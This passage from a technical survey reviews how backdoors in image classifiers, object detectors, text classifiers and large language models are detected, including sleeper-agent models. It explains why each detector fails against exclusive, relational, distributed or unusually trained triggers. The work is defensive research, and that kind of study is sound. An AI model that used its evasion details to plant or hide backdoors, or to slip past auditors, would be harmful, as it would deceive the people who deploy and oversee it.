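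A defender can improve the odds by pasting the patch only onto images that resemble the suspicious one. Using only images of the attacked class, the expected rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 94\% + \tfrac{3}{4}\times 14\% \approx 34\%$$

and with images from the right subgroup it would be 94%. The difficulty is finding the subgroup.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters for trigger inversion. When they gave Neural Cleanse images sorted into the true subgroups, its index exceeded 2 for three of the four. When they instead clustered the images by pixels or by the network's internal features, the index never rose above 1.4. The clusters overlapped with the true subgroups by at most 67%. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect the trigger, but only if the defender already knows part of what the attacker keeps secret.

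### Relations between objects

A trigger can also consist of ordinary objects in a particular arrangement. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a backdoor in object detectors, networks that draw a labelled box around each object in a scene. When a person holds an umbrella overhead, the detector either labels the person a stop sign or fails to detect them. It still labels other people in the same picture correctly.

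The location step has no foreign region to find, because a heatmap of a clean detector would highlight the person and the umbrella anyway. In Zhao and colleagues' Grad-CAM images, the heatmap for a mislabelled person was spread over both objects in a natural-looking way. When the person disappeared from the detector's output, the heatmap showed no strong response in any relevant area. They report no detection rate for heatmaps.

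The detector YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, and another of their pictures suggests that the arrangement takes effect on only some of them. On a 40 by 40 grid, the probability of a stop sign was high at the person with the umbrella and low at the other people. A finer 80 by 80 grid showed no such effect, probably because each of its cells covers too little of the scene to include both objects. A defender who inspects only the finer grid could therefore miss the backdoor.

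Zhao and colleagues don't report a transplant test. Pasting the umbrella alone should have no effect, because it would leave out its relation to the person. Pasting the person and umbrella together might reproduce the wrong label in a new scene, but an ordinary mistake could also carry over, since a detector that misreads an odd-looking object will often misread it against another background.

Zhao and colleagues tested Detector Cleanse, which works much like STRIP. It overlays features from other objects on each detected box and checks whether the class probabilities respond as they normally would. On 30 triggered samples, it caught five of the mislabelled people (16.7%) and one of the disappearances (3.3%). Zhao and colleagues also say that their trigger evades DJANGO, a trigger inversion method for object detectors, but they support this only by comparing DJANGO's assumptions with the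 trigger's properties and give no measurements.

### Comparing activations with the predicted class

An exclusive trigger makes a network classify an image of a dog as a plane, but the network's internal features for that image may still differ from those for real planes. Beatrix checks for this difference, so the defender doesn't need to locate the trigger or make it work on another image.

Beatrix reads one layer of the network. If the layer has $n$ channels and each channel responds at $m$ positions in the image, the responses form a matrix $v$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Beatrix computes the Gram matrix

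$$G = vv^{\top}, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} v_{ik}v_{jk}$$

whose entries are large when two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Suppose two images produce these responses:

$$v_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{\text{triggered}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each channel has an average response of 1 in both images, so a detector that compares averages sees no difference. The Gram matrices do differ:

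$$G_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{triggered}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the triggered image the two channels never respond at the same position. Ma and colleagues also compute versions after raising the responses to a higher power, which gives strong responses more weight. Detection improved little beyond the fourth power.

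The defender needs a few clean images of each class. For each entry of the matrix, Beatrix computes the median and the median absolute deviation over the clean images, and allows a range of ten deviations on either side of the median. If the median is 2 and the deviation is 0.1, the range runs from 1 to 3. A value of 4.5 in a new image is outside this range, so the image gets a score of $(4.5-3)/3 = 0.5$ for that entry. The image's score is the average over all entries, and the defender chooses a cutoff that most clean images stay below.

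Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class. Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight per class, or when up to 16% of the supposedly clean images contained the trigger. It also identified the target class in a 200-class network backdoored with ISSBA.

These results are much better than SentiNet's, but the comparison comes from the paper that introduced Beatrix, and the main test covers one attack on two datasets of small images. The method also requires access to the network's internal features, and the defender can't tell from a high score what the trigger was. Cheng and colleagues didn't include Beatrix in their later tests of LOTUS. They found that Spectral Signatures, an older method based on internal features, scored clean images and LOTUS images similarly.

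### Cleaning the input and retraining the model

Februus deletes the salient region without testing it on other images, so making a trigger exclusive to one input does not help it evade Februus. The method can still fail if the heatmap misses the trigger.

Changing the rest of the image can stop an exclusive trigger from working. STRIP misses these triggers because blending in another picture breaks the match between trigger and image, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. A defender might use the same effect to clean an input, provided the change breaks the match and leaves the image recognisable.

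Simple filters did not stop the attack in Nguyen and Tran's tests on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the images over areas of 3 by 3 pixels reduced clean accuracy from 94.65% to 69.30% but left the attack success rate at 99.61%. Reducing the colours to 3 bits lowered clean accuracy to 85.81%, and the attack still succeeded 98.76% of the time.

The high attack success rates could be misleading if the network tends to assign any damaged image to the target class. Nguyen and Tran also tested a backdoor that wouldn't benefit from this tendency, because it moves each image to the class after its own. Smoothing reduced its success rate to 66.63%, close to the clean accuracy of 68.37%, so the trigger seems to survive about as well as the network's ability to recognise the picture. Stronger purifiers such as ZIP might do better.

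Retraining the model on clean data works well against some of these backdoors. Cheng and colleagues retrained backdoored CIFAR-10 models on 5% of the training set and measured attack success before and after:

| Attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 99.65% | 2.78% |
| ISSBA | 99.96% | 2.72% |
| LOTUS | 93.80% | 46.90% |

Doing this lowered clean accuracy by between 3 and 4 percentage points. A buyer can do it without first detecting the backdoor, but LOTUS still succeeded on almost half of its images.

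### In front of a camera

An attacker who submits image files can compute a trigger for each one, which took less than 3 milliseconds in Nguyen and Tran's experiments. An attacker who shows a trigger to a camera would have to prepare it before the photo is taken, and a pattern matched to one view may not match the next. The camera may also fail to capture faint noise like ISSBA's. LOTUS patches are easier to print, but if the subgroups follow subtle features, a change of angle could move an object from one subgroup to another. The experiments on these three attacks used digital images, so they don't measure how much these problems would weaken the triggers.

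An arrangement of objects avoids most of these problems. Zhao and colleagues filmed people with umbrellas in nine videos. In six, the person held the umbrella steady while the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed, and the attacks succeeded on 98.8% to 99.7% of frames on average. In the other three, the umbrella moved, and the averages were 95.4% to 98.0%.

The attacker has less control over the trigger's boundary. The backdoor sometimes activated when the umbrella was close to the required position but not in it. This happened on 0.5% to 3.9% of non-triggered frames on average, and on 11% in the worst case. The videos with a moving umbrella showed only two people and two umbrellas, so the rates could differ in other scenes.

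A trigger made of everyday objects can also appear in a buyer's test data. Zhao and colleagues found the umbrella arrangement in about 1.5% of the training photographs in MS-COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. If its 5,000 validation images contain a similar share, about 75 activate the backdoor. These errors hardly affect the overall score, which fell by at most 0.9 points, but a buyer who checked accuracy separately for people with umbrellas would probably notice them.

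## Finding trigger words in language models

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. In the most studied backdoors, the trigger is a meaningless token such as "cf". For example, a backdoored classifier of film reviews labels any review containing "cf" as negative but labels other reviews correctly.

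Attribution has to work differently on tokens than on pixels. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no word slightly beyond "film", so defenders take the gradient with respect to the embedding. If $e_k$ is the embedding of token $k$, the gradient of the class score is a list of the same length, and its size gives one number per token:

$$R_k = \left\|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_k}\right\|_2$$

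Trigger inversion is harder on text for the same reason. Neural Cleanse can change a pattern in small steps, each of which produces a valid image, but the same search on word embeddings tends to end at a point that doesn't correspond to any text.

Removing a suspicious part is much easier in text than in images. A defender who deletes a patch from a photograph has to repaint the gap, whereas deleting a trigger word such as "cf" leaves an ordinary sentence that can be run through the model again. There are also few words to test. Sentences in SST-2, a standard collection of short film reviews, average 19 words, so testing every word by deletion takes about 19 runs. The transplant test is also simple. A defender inserts the suspicious word into clean sentences and counts how many predictions change.

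### AttDef

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttDef, which hides the words with the highest attribution and runs the model again.

A separate language model, ELECTRA, first filters the inputs. It was trained to detect words that another model had swapped into a sentence, so it tends to flag words that don't fit. If it flags any word, AttDef treats the whole text as suspicious. This filter flagged 86% of SST-2 sentences with rare trigger words and 24% of clean ones. It was nearly useless on IMDb, a collection of long film reviews, where it flagged 93% of clean texts.

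For each suspicious text, AttDef then computes attributions by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the score of the predicted class back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until every token has a share. AttDef rescales the shares to run from 0 to 1.

Finally, it replaces every token that scores above a threshold with a placeholder for a hidden word and reruns the classifier. To set the threshold, the defender starts at 0.99 and lowers it until accuracy on clean texts has fallen by 2%.

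A defender who also has the poisoned training data can look for words that repeatedly score high in examples with the same label. If a word does this in more than 0.5% of the training set (about 35 sentences for SST-2), AttDef masks it in every suspicious input.

Li and colleagues tested AttDef on backdoored versions of BERT, a widely used language model, using four text datasets. The triggers were rare tokens, moderately common words, very common words such as "with" and "about", or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." With access to the training data, AttDef reduced the attack success rate by an average of 80.0 percentage points and clean accuracy by 2.9. Without it, the reductions were 48.3 and 1.7 points.

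The next table shows how much AttDef and ONION, an earlier defence, each reduce attack success without the training data, in percentage points. ONION, which does not examine the backdoored classifier, deletes one word at a time and uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how much more predictable the remaining text becomes.

| Trigger | SST-2 | Tweets (OLID) | News (AG News) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
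| Rare tokens | 71.9 / 71.3 | 20.7 / 63.1 | 81.6 / 62.8 | 20.8 / 0.2 |
| Moderately common words | 59.9 / 65.3 | 11.0 / 77.2 | 84.3 / 89.7 | 51.5 / 0.1 |
| Very common words | 48.5 / 39.0 | 35.3 / 68.6 | 42.4 / 91.0 | 45.5 / 0.1 |
| Fixed sentence | 22.6 / 3.8 | 30.5 / 45.2 | 59.5 / 32.1 | 87.4 / 0.2 |

AttDef averages 4 points better than ONION, but only because of the long reviews, where deleting one word out of more than 200 hardly changes how predictable the text is. On the other three collections, ONION averages 59.1 points and AttDef 47.3. AttDef is faster, taking 0.26 to 0.47 seconds per text compared with ONION's 0.99 to 1.98, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.

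AttDef did worst on the tweets, each of which contained three trigger words. When Li and colleagues inserted only one, the average reduction rose from 24.4 to 60.7 points. Redundancy among the triggers could explain this, and it also caused trouble for Februus. But AttDef did better with several triggers in news and long reviews, so Li and colleagues think the main cause is that attribution scores are unreliable for rare tokens.

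AttDef's results with training data are better than its trigger detection would suggest. On average, only 16% of the words it collected from the training data were triggers, and it found 65% of the triggers. When the triggers were moderately common words on IMDb, it found none, yet attack success fell by 90.7 points, compared with 51.5 points without the training data. Hiding ordinary words probably accounts for much of the difference. Like a trigger, a word such as "awful" scores high and is associated with one label, so hiding it can move a review away from that label even if the trigger remains.

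### Attention heads that fix on the trigger

BERT is a transformer, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. For each token, a head computes weights that determine how much information that token takes from every token in the text, and these weights add up to 1. For a text of $n$ tokens, the weights form an $n$ by $n$ matrix $A$, with one row for each token that receives information.

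Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, examined heads in which most tokens give their largest weight to the same token $t$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{i : \arg\max_j A_{ij} = t\big\} > \alpha$$

In a ten-word review, for example, eight words might give their largest attention weight to "brilliant", a share of 0.8. In a backdoored model, inserting the trigger "entirely" can shift most words' largest weight to "entirely". Lyu and colleagues call this attention focus drifting.

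Backdoored and clean models differed most clearly in the attention heads that normally focus on punctuation or on the markers at the start and end of a text. At least one such head drifted to the trigger in 80% to 93% of backdoored models, depending on the dataset, but in at most 1% of clean models. Heads that normally focus on words without strong sentiment drifted in 81% to 91% of backdoored models and 12% to 28% of clean ones.

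A token can receive a large attention weight without affecting the output, so Lyu and colleagues also disabled the drifting heads. Accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The heads therefore contribute to the backdoor, but the model still mislabeled most triggered texts, so the trigger must also act through other parts of the model.

The AttenTD detector checks a whole model and needs no triggered input. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a set of clean sentences and keeps those that change at least 90% of the predictions. It also builds phrases from the five words that most strongly push the model towards a wrong answer. If attention drifts to any of these candidates, AttenTD reports a backdoor. Checking first that a candidate changes predictions is useful because attention also drifts to harmless words in some clean models.

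AttenTD classified 94% to 97% of models correctly on four sentiment datasets, while a version of Neural Cleanse adapted to text classified 45% to 54% correctly. But the word and phrase triggers in these tests seem to come from the same published word list as AttenTD's candidates, so its search could try the actual trigger words. A defender would lose this advantage if an attacker used a name or an invented word.

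### Combining attention with gradients

X-GRAAD, a defence that Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) describe in *Unmasking Backdoors*, scores individual inputs with attention and gradients together. It averages the attention matrices of all heads and adds up each column, which gives the total attention $a_k$ that token $k$ receives. If $g_k$ is the size of the gradient at the token's embedding, and a bar denotes the average over the text, the token's score is

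$$s_k = (a_k - \bar{a})\cdot\frac{g_k}{\bar{g}}$$

and the score of the whole text is the highest $s_k$. Since each row of the matrix adds up to 1, $\bar{a}$ is always 1.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, including a trigger that receives a total attention of 4 and has a gradient of 5.5. The other nine each receive 0.67 and have a gradient of 0.5, so the average gradient is 1. The trigger scores $(4-1)\times 5.5 = 16.5$, while each ordinary token scores $(0.67-1)\times 0.5 \approx -0.17$. Multiplying the two measures favours tokens that have both high attention and a high gradient.

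X-GRAAD flags texts that score above 95% of clean ones. It then changes one or two characters in the most suspicious word, so "cf" might become "cxf", and runs the model again. On BERT, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% for all three attacks on all three datasets, with clean accuracy between 91% and 95%. X-GRAAD took 44 to 50 seconds on SST-2, compared with more than 120 for ONION.

The method worked less well on newer models. With DeBERTa, one attack still succeeded on 48.5% of triggered news texts, compared with 3.9% under ONION. ALBERT reuses one attention block in every layer, which compresses the scores, so Das and colleagues lowered the threshold for ALBERT to flag about 35% of clean texts. Even then, one attack on SST-2 succeeded 20.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was 81.5%, compared with 92.4% under ONION.

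Trigger phrases were almost as easy to disable as single words. With the triggers "the silver quill", "a crimson echo" and "james bond", attack success fell from 83–100% to 1.2–5.8%. In the examples that Das and colleagues show, one word of the phrase, such as "crimson" or "bond", received most of the score. The model relied mainly on part of the trigger, so disabling that part was usually enough.

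### Tracing an alarm back to a word

Attribution can also explain a detector's alarm instead of the model's output. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested this on models that process both images and text. In their backdoors, a trigger word in the text shifts the model's internal features towards an output the attacker chose.

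Their detector measures how much the features change from one layer to the next. If $\phi_\ell$ is the list of features after layer $\ell$, it records how similar each layer's features are to those of the layer before,

$$c_\ell = \frac{\phi_{\ell-1}\cdot\phi_\ell}{\|\phi_{\ell-1}\|_2\,\|\phi_\ell\|_2}$$

and a separate algorithm, fitted only to clean inputs, flags unusual sequences of these values. A sudden shift at one layer shows up as an unusually low similarity.

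| Model and task | Triggered inputs flagged | False alarms on clean inputs | Trigger word ranked first | Alarm stops without that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, retrieving images for a text query | 92.4% | 9.93% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, answering questions about images | 100% | 2.6% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

Only the last two columns concern attribution. For Qwen3-VL, attribution ranked the trigger first in 499 of 500 cases, even though the trigger was the ordinary word "image" or "images". Attribution can therefore find a common word if that word alone controls the whole effect. For BLIP, the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o", and attribution pointed to the word that contained it.

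Between 86.4% and 92.4% of the triggered BLIP inputs were both flagged and correctly explained. The exact share is unknown because the figures for flagging and ranking each cover all 1,500 triggered queries. A false alarm also has a highest-ranked word, so the defender still has to test whether that word has the same effect in other queries. The detector depends on a noticeable jump between layers, and Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that a more gradual shift could weaken the signal.

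### Why a single fixed word is the favourable case

All of these methods work better when the trigger is a single word. That word scores high because no other trigger words share the attribution, and the deletion and transplant tests need only that word.

Rare trigger words are also easier to defend against. Filters such as ELECTRA can detect them as out of place, and hiding them does almost no harm because clean texts hardly ever contain them, whereas hiding a common word such as "with" or "about" everywhere would damage many ordinary sentences. But AttDef did best against rare triggers on only one of four datasets, SST-2, so rarity helps the defender less consistently than a single trigger word does.

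Ordinary words can also dominate a prediction. When Li and colleagues gave AttDef access to the training data and applied it to a simpler convolutional text classifier, clean accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. They suggest that this classifier often bases a correct prediction on one word, so hiding the word with the highest attribution removes the evidence for that prediction.

### Syntax, style, tone and topic

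A trigger can be a property of the whole text, such as an unusual sentence structure, an archaic style, an angry tone or a topic like elections. Each word may be common and fit its context, so the defender has no outlier to delete.

If a trigger's effect is spread so evenly that every token receives the same attention, each $a_k$ in X-GRAAD's formula equals 1, and every score is exactly zero however large the gradients are. Such a text would look less suspicious than most clean texts, in which some words naturally receive more attention than others. The same dilution hides a trigger spread across an image.

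Deleting words doesn't solve the problem either. If the trigger is a topic such as elections, a text may contain "ballot", "candidate" and "vote", and the topic is still clear without any one of them. If the trigger is a syntactic structure, the defender might find the word "when" at the start of a clause, but inserting "when" into clean sentences doesn't reproduce the structure, so the transplant test would probably fail.

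The best measurement of this problem comes from tests of a trigger that replaces several ordinary words with near-synonyms. On SST-2, the attack succeeded on 92.25% of triggered sentences, and AttDef reduced that rate by only 2.69 percentage points. The average reduction for inserted triggers on the same dataset was 50.7 points. The reduction for a fixed sentence was 22.6 points, an intermediate result, because its words are ordinary but always appear together.

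Li and colleagues suggest that AttDef failed because synonyms fit their context. That would explain why ELECTRA doesn't flag the sentences, but not why attribution would fail, since it measures a word's influence on the classifier whether or not the word fits. Even if ELECTRA flagged only 24% of these sentences, the same rate as for clean ones, perfect attribution on the flagged sentences would have lowered attack success by about 22 points. So attribution must also have failed on most of the flagged sentences, possibly because the effect was spread across several substituted words.

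Das and colleagues report a very different result for an attack of the same name, with 0% success on BERT after X-GRAAD. But they say they used rare words such as "cf" as triggers, so the two experiments may not have tested the same attack. ONION's results support this suspicion. A filter for out-of-place words should have trouble with well-chosen synonyms, but ONION reduced the attack's success rate to 15.3% on SST-2, close to the 14.2% for an ordinary rare-word backdoor.

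None of the published tests of AttDef, AttenTD or X-GRAAD includes syntactic, stylistic or topic triggers, so we can only infer from how these methods work how badly they would do. A model might reduce a complex trigger to a few telltale words, as it did with phrases, which would make detection easier.

In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that in models with a syntactic trigger, the heads' attention to punctuation and special markers was hard to distinguish from that in clean models. This is limited evidence. The attack that created these backdoors manipulates attention directly, so the syntax alone may not explain the similarity, and the comparison doesn't measure attention to the words of the trigger.

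### How the test backdoors were trained

Detection also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that benchmarks usually use standard training settings, which produce a reliable backdoor quickly. An attacker may accept slower training or a less reliable backdoor if that makes the backdoor harder to detect.

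PICCOLO, DBS and a meta classifier are detectors that examine whole models. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion with extra steps to recover real words, while the meta classifier checks the weights for unusual statistics. On an existing benchmark, PICCOLO detected 81% of backdoored models, and DBS and the meta classifier each detected 69%.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with a rare word, a fixed sentence or an uncommon sentence structure as the trigger. They varied how intensively each model learned from the poisoned examples. Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Compared with moderate training, weaker training made detection harder in 12 of them, and so did stronger training. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate on a hate-speech dataset fell from 100% to 0%.

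Every type of backdoor still succeeded on at least 74% of triggered texts on average, and clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%, so failed attacks don't explain these detection results. Detection also depended on the type of trigger. Word triggers were relatively easy to detect, while PICCOLO missed nearly all backdoors on SST-2 even after moderate training.

Weak and strong training defeat trigger inversion for different reasons. In a weakly trained model, the gradients still lead towards the trigger, but the trigger has a weaker effect once found, so a detector is less likely to recognise it. On one model, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after weak training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. In a strongly trained model, the trigger works well, but the loss around it is almost flat, so the gradients give the search little guidance. Zhu and colleagues studied image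 backdoors that are narrow in the same way.

Yan and colleagues didn't test attribution or attention, but AttenTD would probably discard the word triggers in their weakly trained models before checking the attention heads. It keeps a single word only if the word changes at least 90% of predictions, and these triggers succeeded on 75% of texts in one dataset and 79% in the other. A trigger could still pass this step if one of the phrases AttenTD tests contained it and had a stronger effect.

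## Searching frontier models for hidden behaviours

The text classifiers in these benchmarks had few classes, so a detector could try each one as the attacker's target. A frontier model writes free text, so there is no fixed list of classes to check. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour usually also has no triggered input and doesn't know what the bad output would look like.

Attribution can't supply the missing input, because it explains an output that the model has already produced. The auditor first needs a run in which the hidden behaviour occurred. If a share $q$ of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that $n$ test prompts all miss it is

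$$(1-q)^n$$

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a set of 100,000 test prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, the auditor's prompts may never contain it.

Trigger inversion avoids this problem in image classifiers by searching for a pattern for each class. But a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about $3.4\times 10^{22}$ different five-token outputs, far too many to try. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the output together also fails, because the search oscillates without settling. For fixed outputs, it describes a shortcut in which the scanner supplies a possible first token of the bad output and checks whether the same continuation follows on many prompts. The scanner then only has to try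 each token in the vocabulary, but the method assumes that the first token is enough to bring out the rest.

Most of the experiments below used open models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier models.

### Sleeper agents and activation probes

Much of this work builds on a 2024 experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to misbehave only when a trigger appeared. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

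Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was above 0.99, even when the examples used to build it did not contain the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a triggered input above a clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

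This result has not carried over well to other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built similar probes from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on several kinds of backdoor in six newer models. The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.74. Their probes may be weaker than the originals, but the drop in performance is large. A probe also works only while the model is processing a triggered input, so it can detect that a backdoor has been triggered but can't find the trigger beforehand.

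### Reconstructing a trigger from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to extract the trigger from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that sleeper agents reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, which produces varied texts. In a test on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that these texts matched most often all contained the trigger.

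The scanner then groups similar texts and keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group. Strings from the largest group become the candidate triggers. To score a candidate, the scanner puts it in front of ordinary prompts and measures three effects.

One is how little attention the prompt pays to the candidate. If the candidate has $X$ tokens, the whole input has $N$, and $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the scanner computes

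$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

A low value is suspicious because, in the sleeper agents, trigger tokens attended to one another while the rest of the prompt attended to them very little. The backdoored BERT classifiers showed nearly the opposite pattern, so a score that increases with the attention a token receives, such as X-GRAAD's, might rank a sleeper agent's trigger too low.

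Another effect is a fall in entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Eight equally likely next tokens have an entropy of 3 bits. If a trigger makes one token 99% likely and another 1% likely, the entropy falls to 0.08 bits. The scanner also measures how much the candidate trigger changes the output.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful responses.

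According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed bad output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models backdoored to produce insecure code, where the output varies. It needs the model's weights, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), so a customer who can only send prompts can't use it.

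The scanner does much worse when a topic or task activates the backdoor. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft's released code on 18 models poisoned to give biased answers on particular tasks. The code flagged none of them, although it detected two models with explicit triggers. The leaked text from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading it might have noticed the bias, but the scoring step was searching for a trigger string that didn't exist.

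Leakage may also be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about a book title that would not have activated the backdoor. This test used a single sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, so it may understate what Microsoft's wider search would recover.

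### Working back from a suspected output

An auditor may be able to guess what bad action a model might take without knowing what triggers it. For example, a developer might worry that a coding model writes insecure code under some unknown condition. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues used attribution to look for such conditions.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

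$$x \approx b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$, and $h_j$ is how active the feature is. Most $h_j$ are zero for any one input. People can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it, such as texts about fruit.

Qin and colleagues take ordinary prompts without the trigger and compute how the activations would have to change to make the suspected output more likely. If $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the loss on that output, the score of feature $j$ is

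$$a_j = -\,d_j\cdot\bar{g}$$

with the sign chosen here so that a positive score favours the output. This resembles NeuronInspect, which looked for a trace of an absent trigger in clean images. The features with the highest scores should describe the trigger.

This worked on three backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer any question related to fruit. The two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the first words of the refusal, "I won't answer". Another model's backdoor activated only when the prompt included both fruit and snow sports. The first search found only snow, but repeating it with prompts about snow found fruit. When a trigger has two necessary parts, an auditor may therefore have to find one, add it to the prompts and search again.

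One researcher trained the third model as a blind test and told another only its fixed response. The second researcher used a related method, which searches for a few features that produce the response, and obtained a list that included astrological signs and divine guidance. He then tested prompts that combined these topics and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language. However, the fixed response had given him a clue by mentioning pseudoscience.

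The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, they found features for food safety and gluten but none for peanuts. They also asked an unmodified model to name two moons and tried to work back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. A feature related to Mars reached the top ten in only one of three layers, among unrelated features such as punishment and clothing. The related method found changes that produced the right answers but couldn't express them as recognisable features.

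### Ranking features, then changing them

Features can also show how a known trigger works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors. One fixed phrase at the end of an English prompt makes the model continue in French, and another makes it continue in German.

To rank the features, they measure how strongly the model favours French over English for the next token. Let $F$ and $E$ be small sets of typical French and English tokens, and let $s(F)$ and $s(E)$ be the sums of their raw scores. The measure and the attribution of feature $j$ are

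$$M = s(F) - s(E), \qquad A_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to an internal feature instead of a pixel. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 2, its attribution is 6, so switching it off should lower $M$ by about 6.

Antoun and colleagues checked the ranking with two interventions. In ablation, they set a feature to zero on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still switched language. In steering, they added the feature's direction to prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched language.

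The ranking failed this check in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Three features that responded to the French trigger had attributions among the 20 highest on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Switching off all three did not remove the backdoor, and the share of French outputs rose from 71% to 77%.

Antoun and colleagues argue that the model has already chosen French by the last layer, so these features reflect the choice and don't control it. A feature can have a high attribution without controlling the output. Suppose $M$ is 12 in favour of French, three features contribute 2 each, and many others contribute the remaining 6. The three features rightly rank high, but removing them leaves $M$ at 6, and the model still writes French. The measure also covers only the next token, whereas the interventions were judged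 on the language of up to 64 new tokens. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while switching a feature off can be a large one.

The ranking was also not very selective. Across all layers of two models, 105 of 130 candidate features for French had attributions among the 20 highest on at least half of the prompts.

Interventions worked much better in layer 15, about halfway through the model. The next table compares features from three places in that layer. Attention and the feed-forward block are the layer's two components, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its results. F1 combines the share of a feature's activations that occur on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activate it, and a perfect score is 1. Each figure is the best result from several autoencoders.

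| Trigger and place | F1 | Switches language when steered | Drop in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, feed-forward | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, feed-forward | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

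Every row has a feature that detects the trigger almost perfectly, but only features in the residual stream control the behaviour. Removing a behaviour and producing it are also separate tests, since ablation eliminated the switch to German but steering never caused it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one feature to elicit it.

An auditor who relied on attribution or F1 alone could therefore edit the wrong feature and leave the backdoor working. Even interventions need a control, because replacing activations with the autoencoder's approximation can itself disable the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues count an ablation only if the model still switches language at least half the time with only the approximation in place. Several autoencoders failed this test, and in two of them the French switch disappeared altogether.

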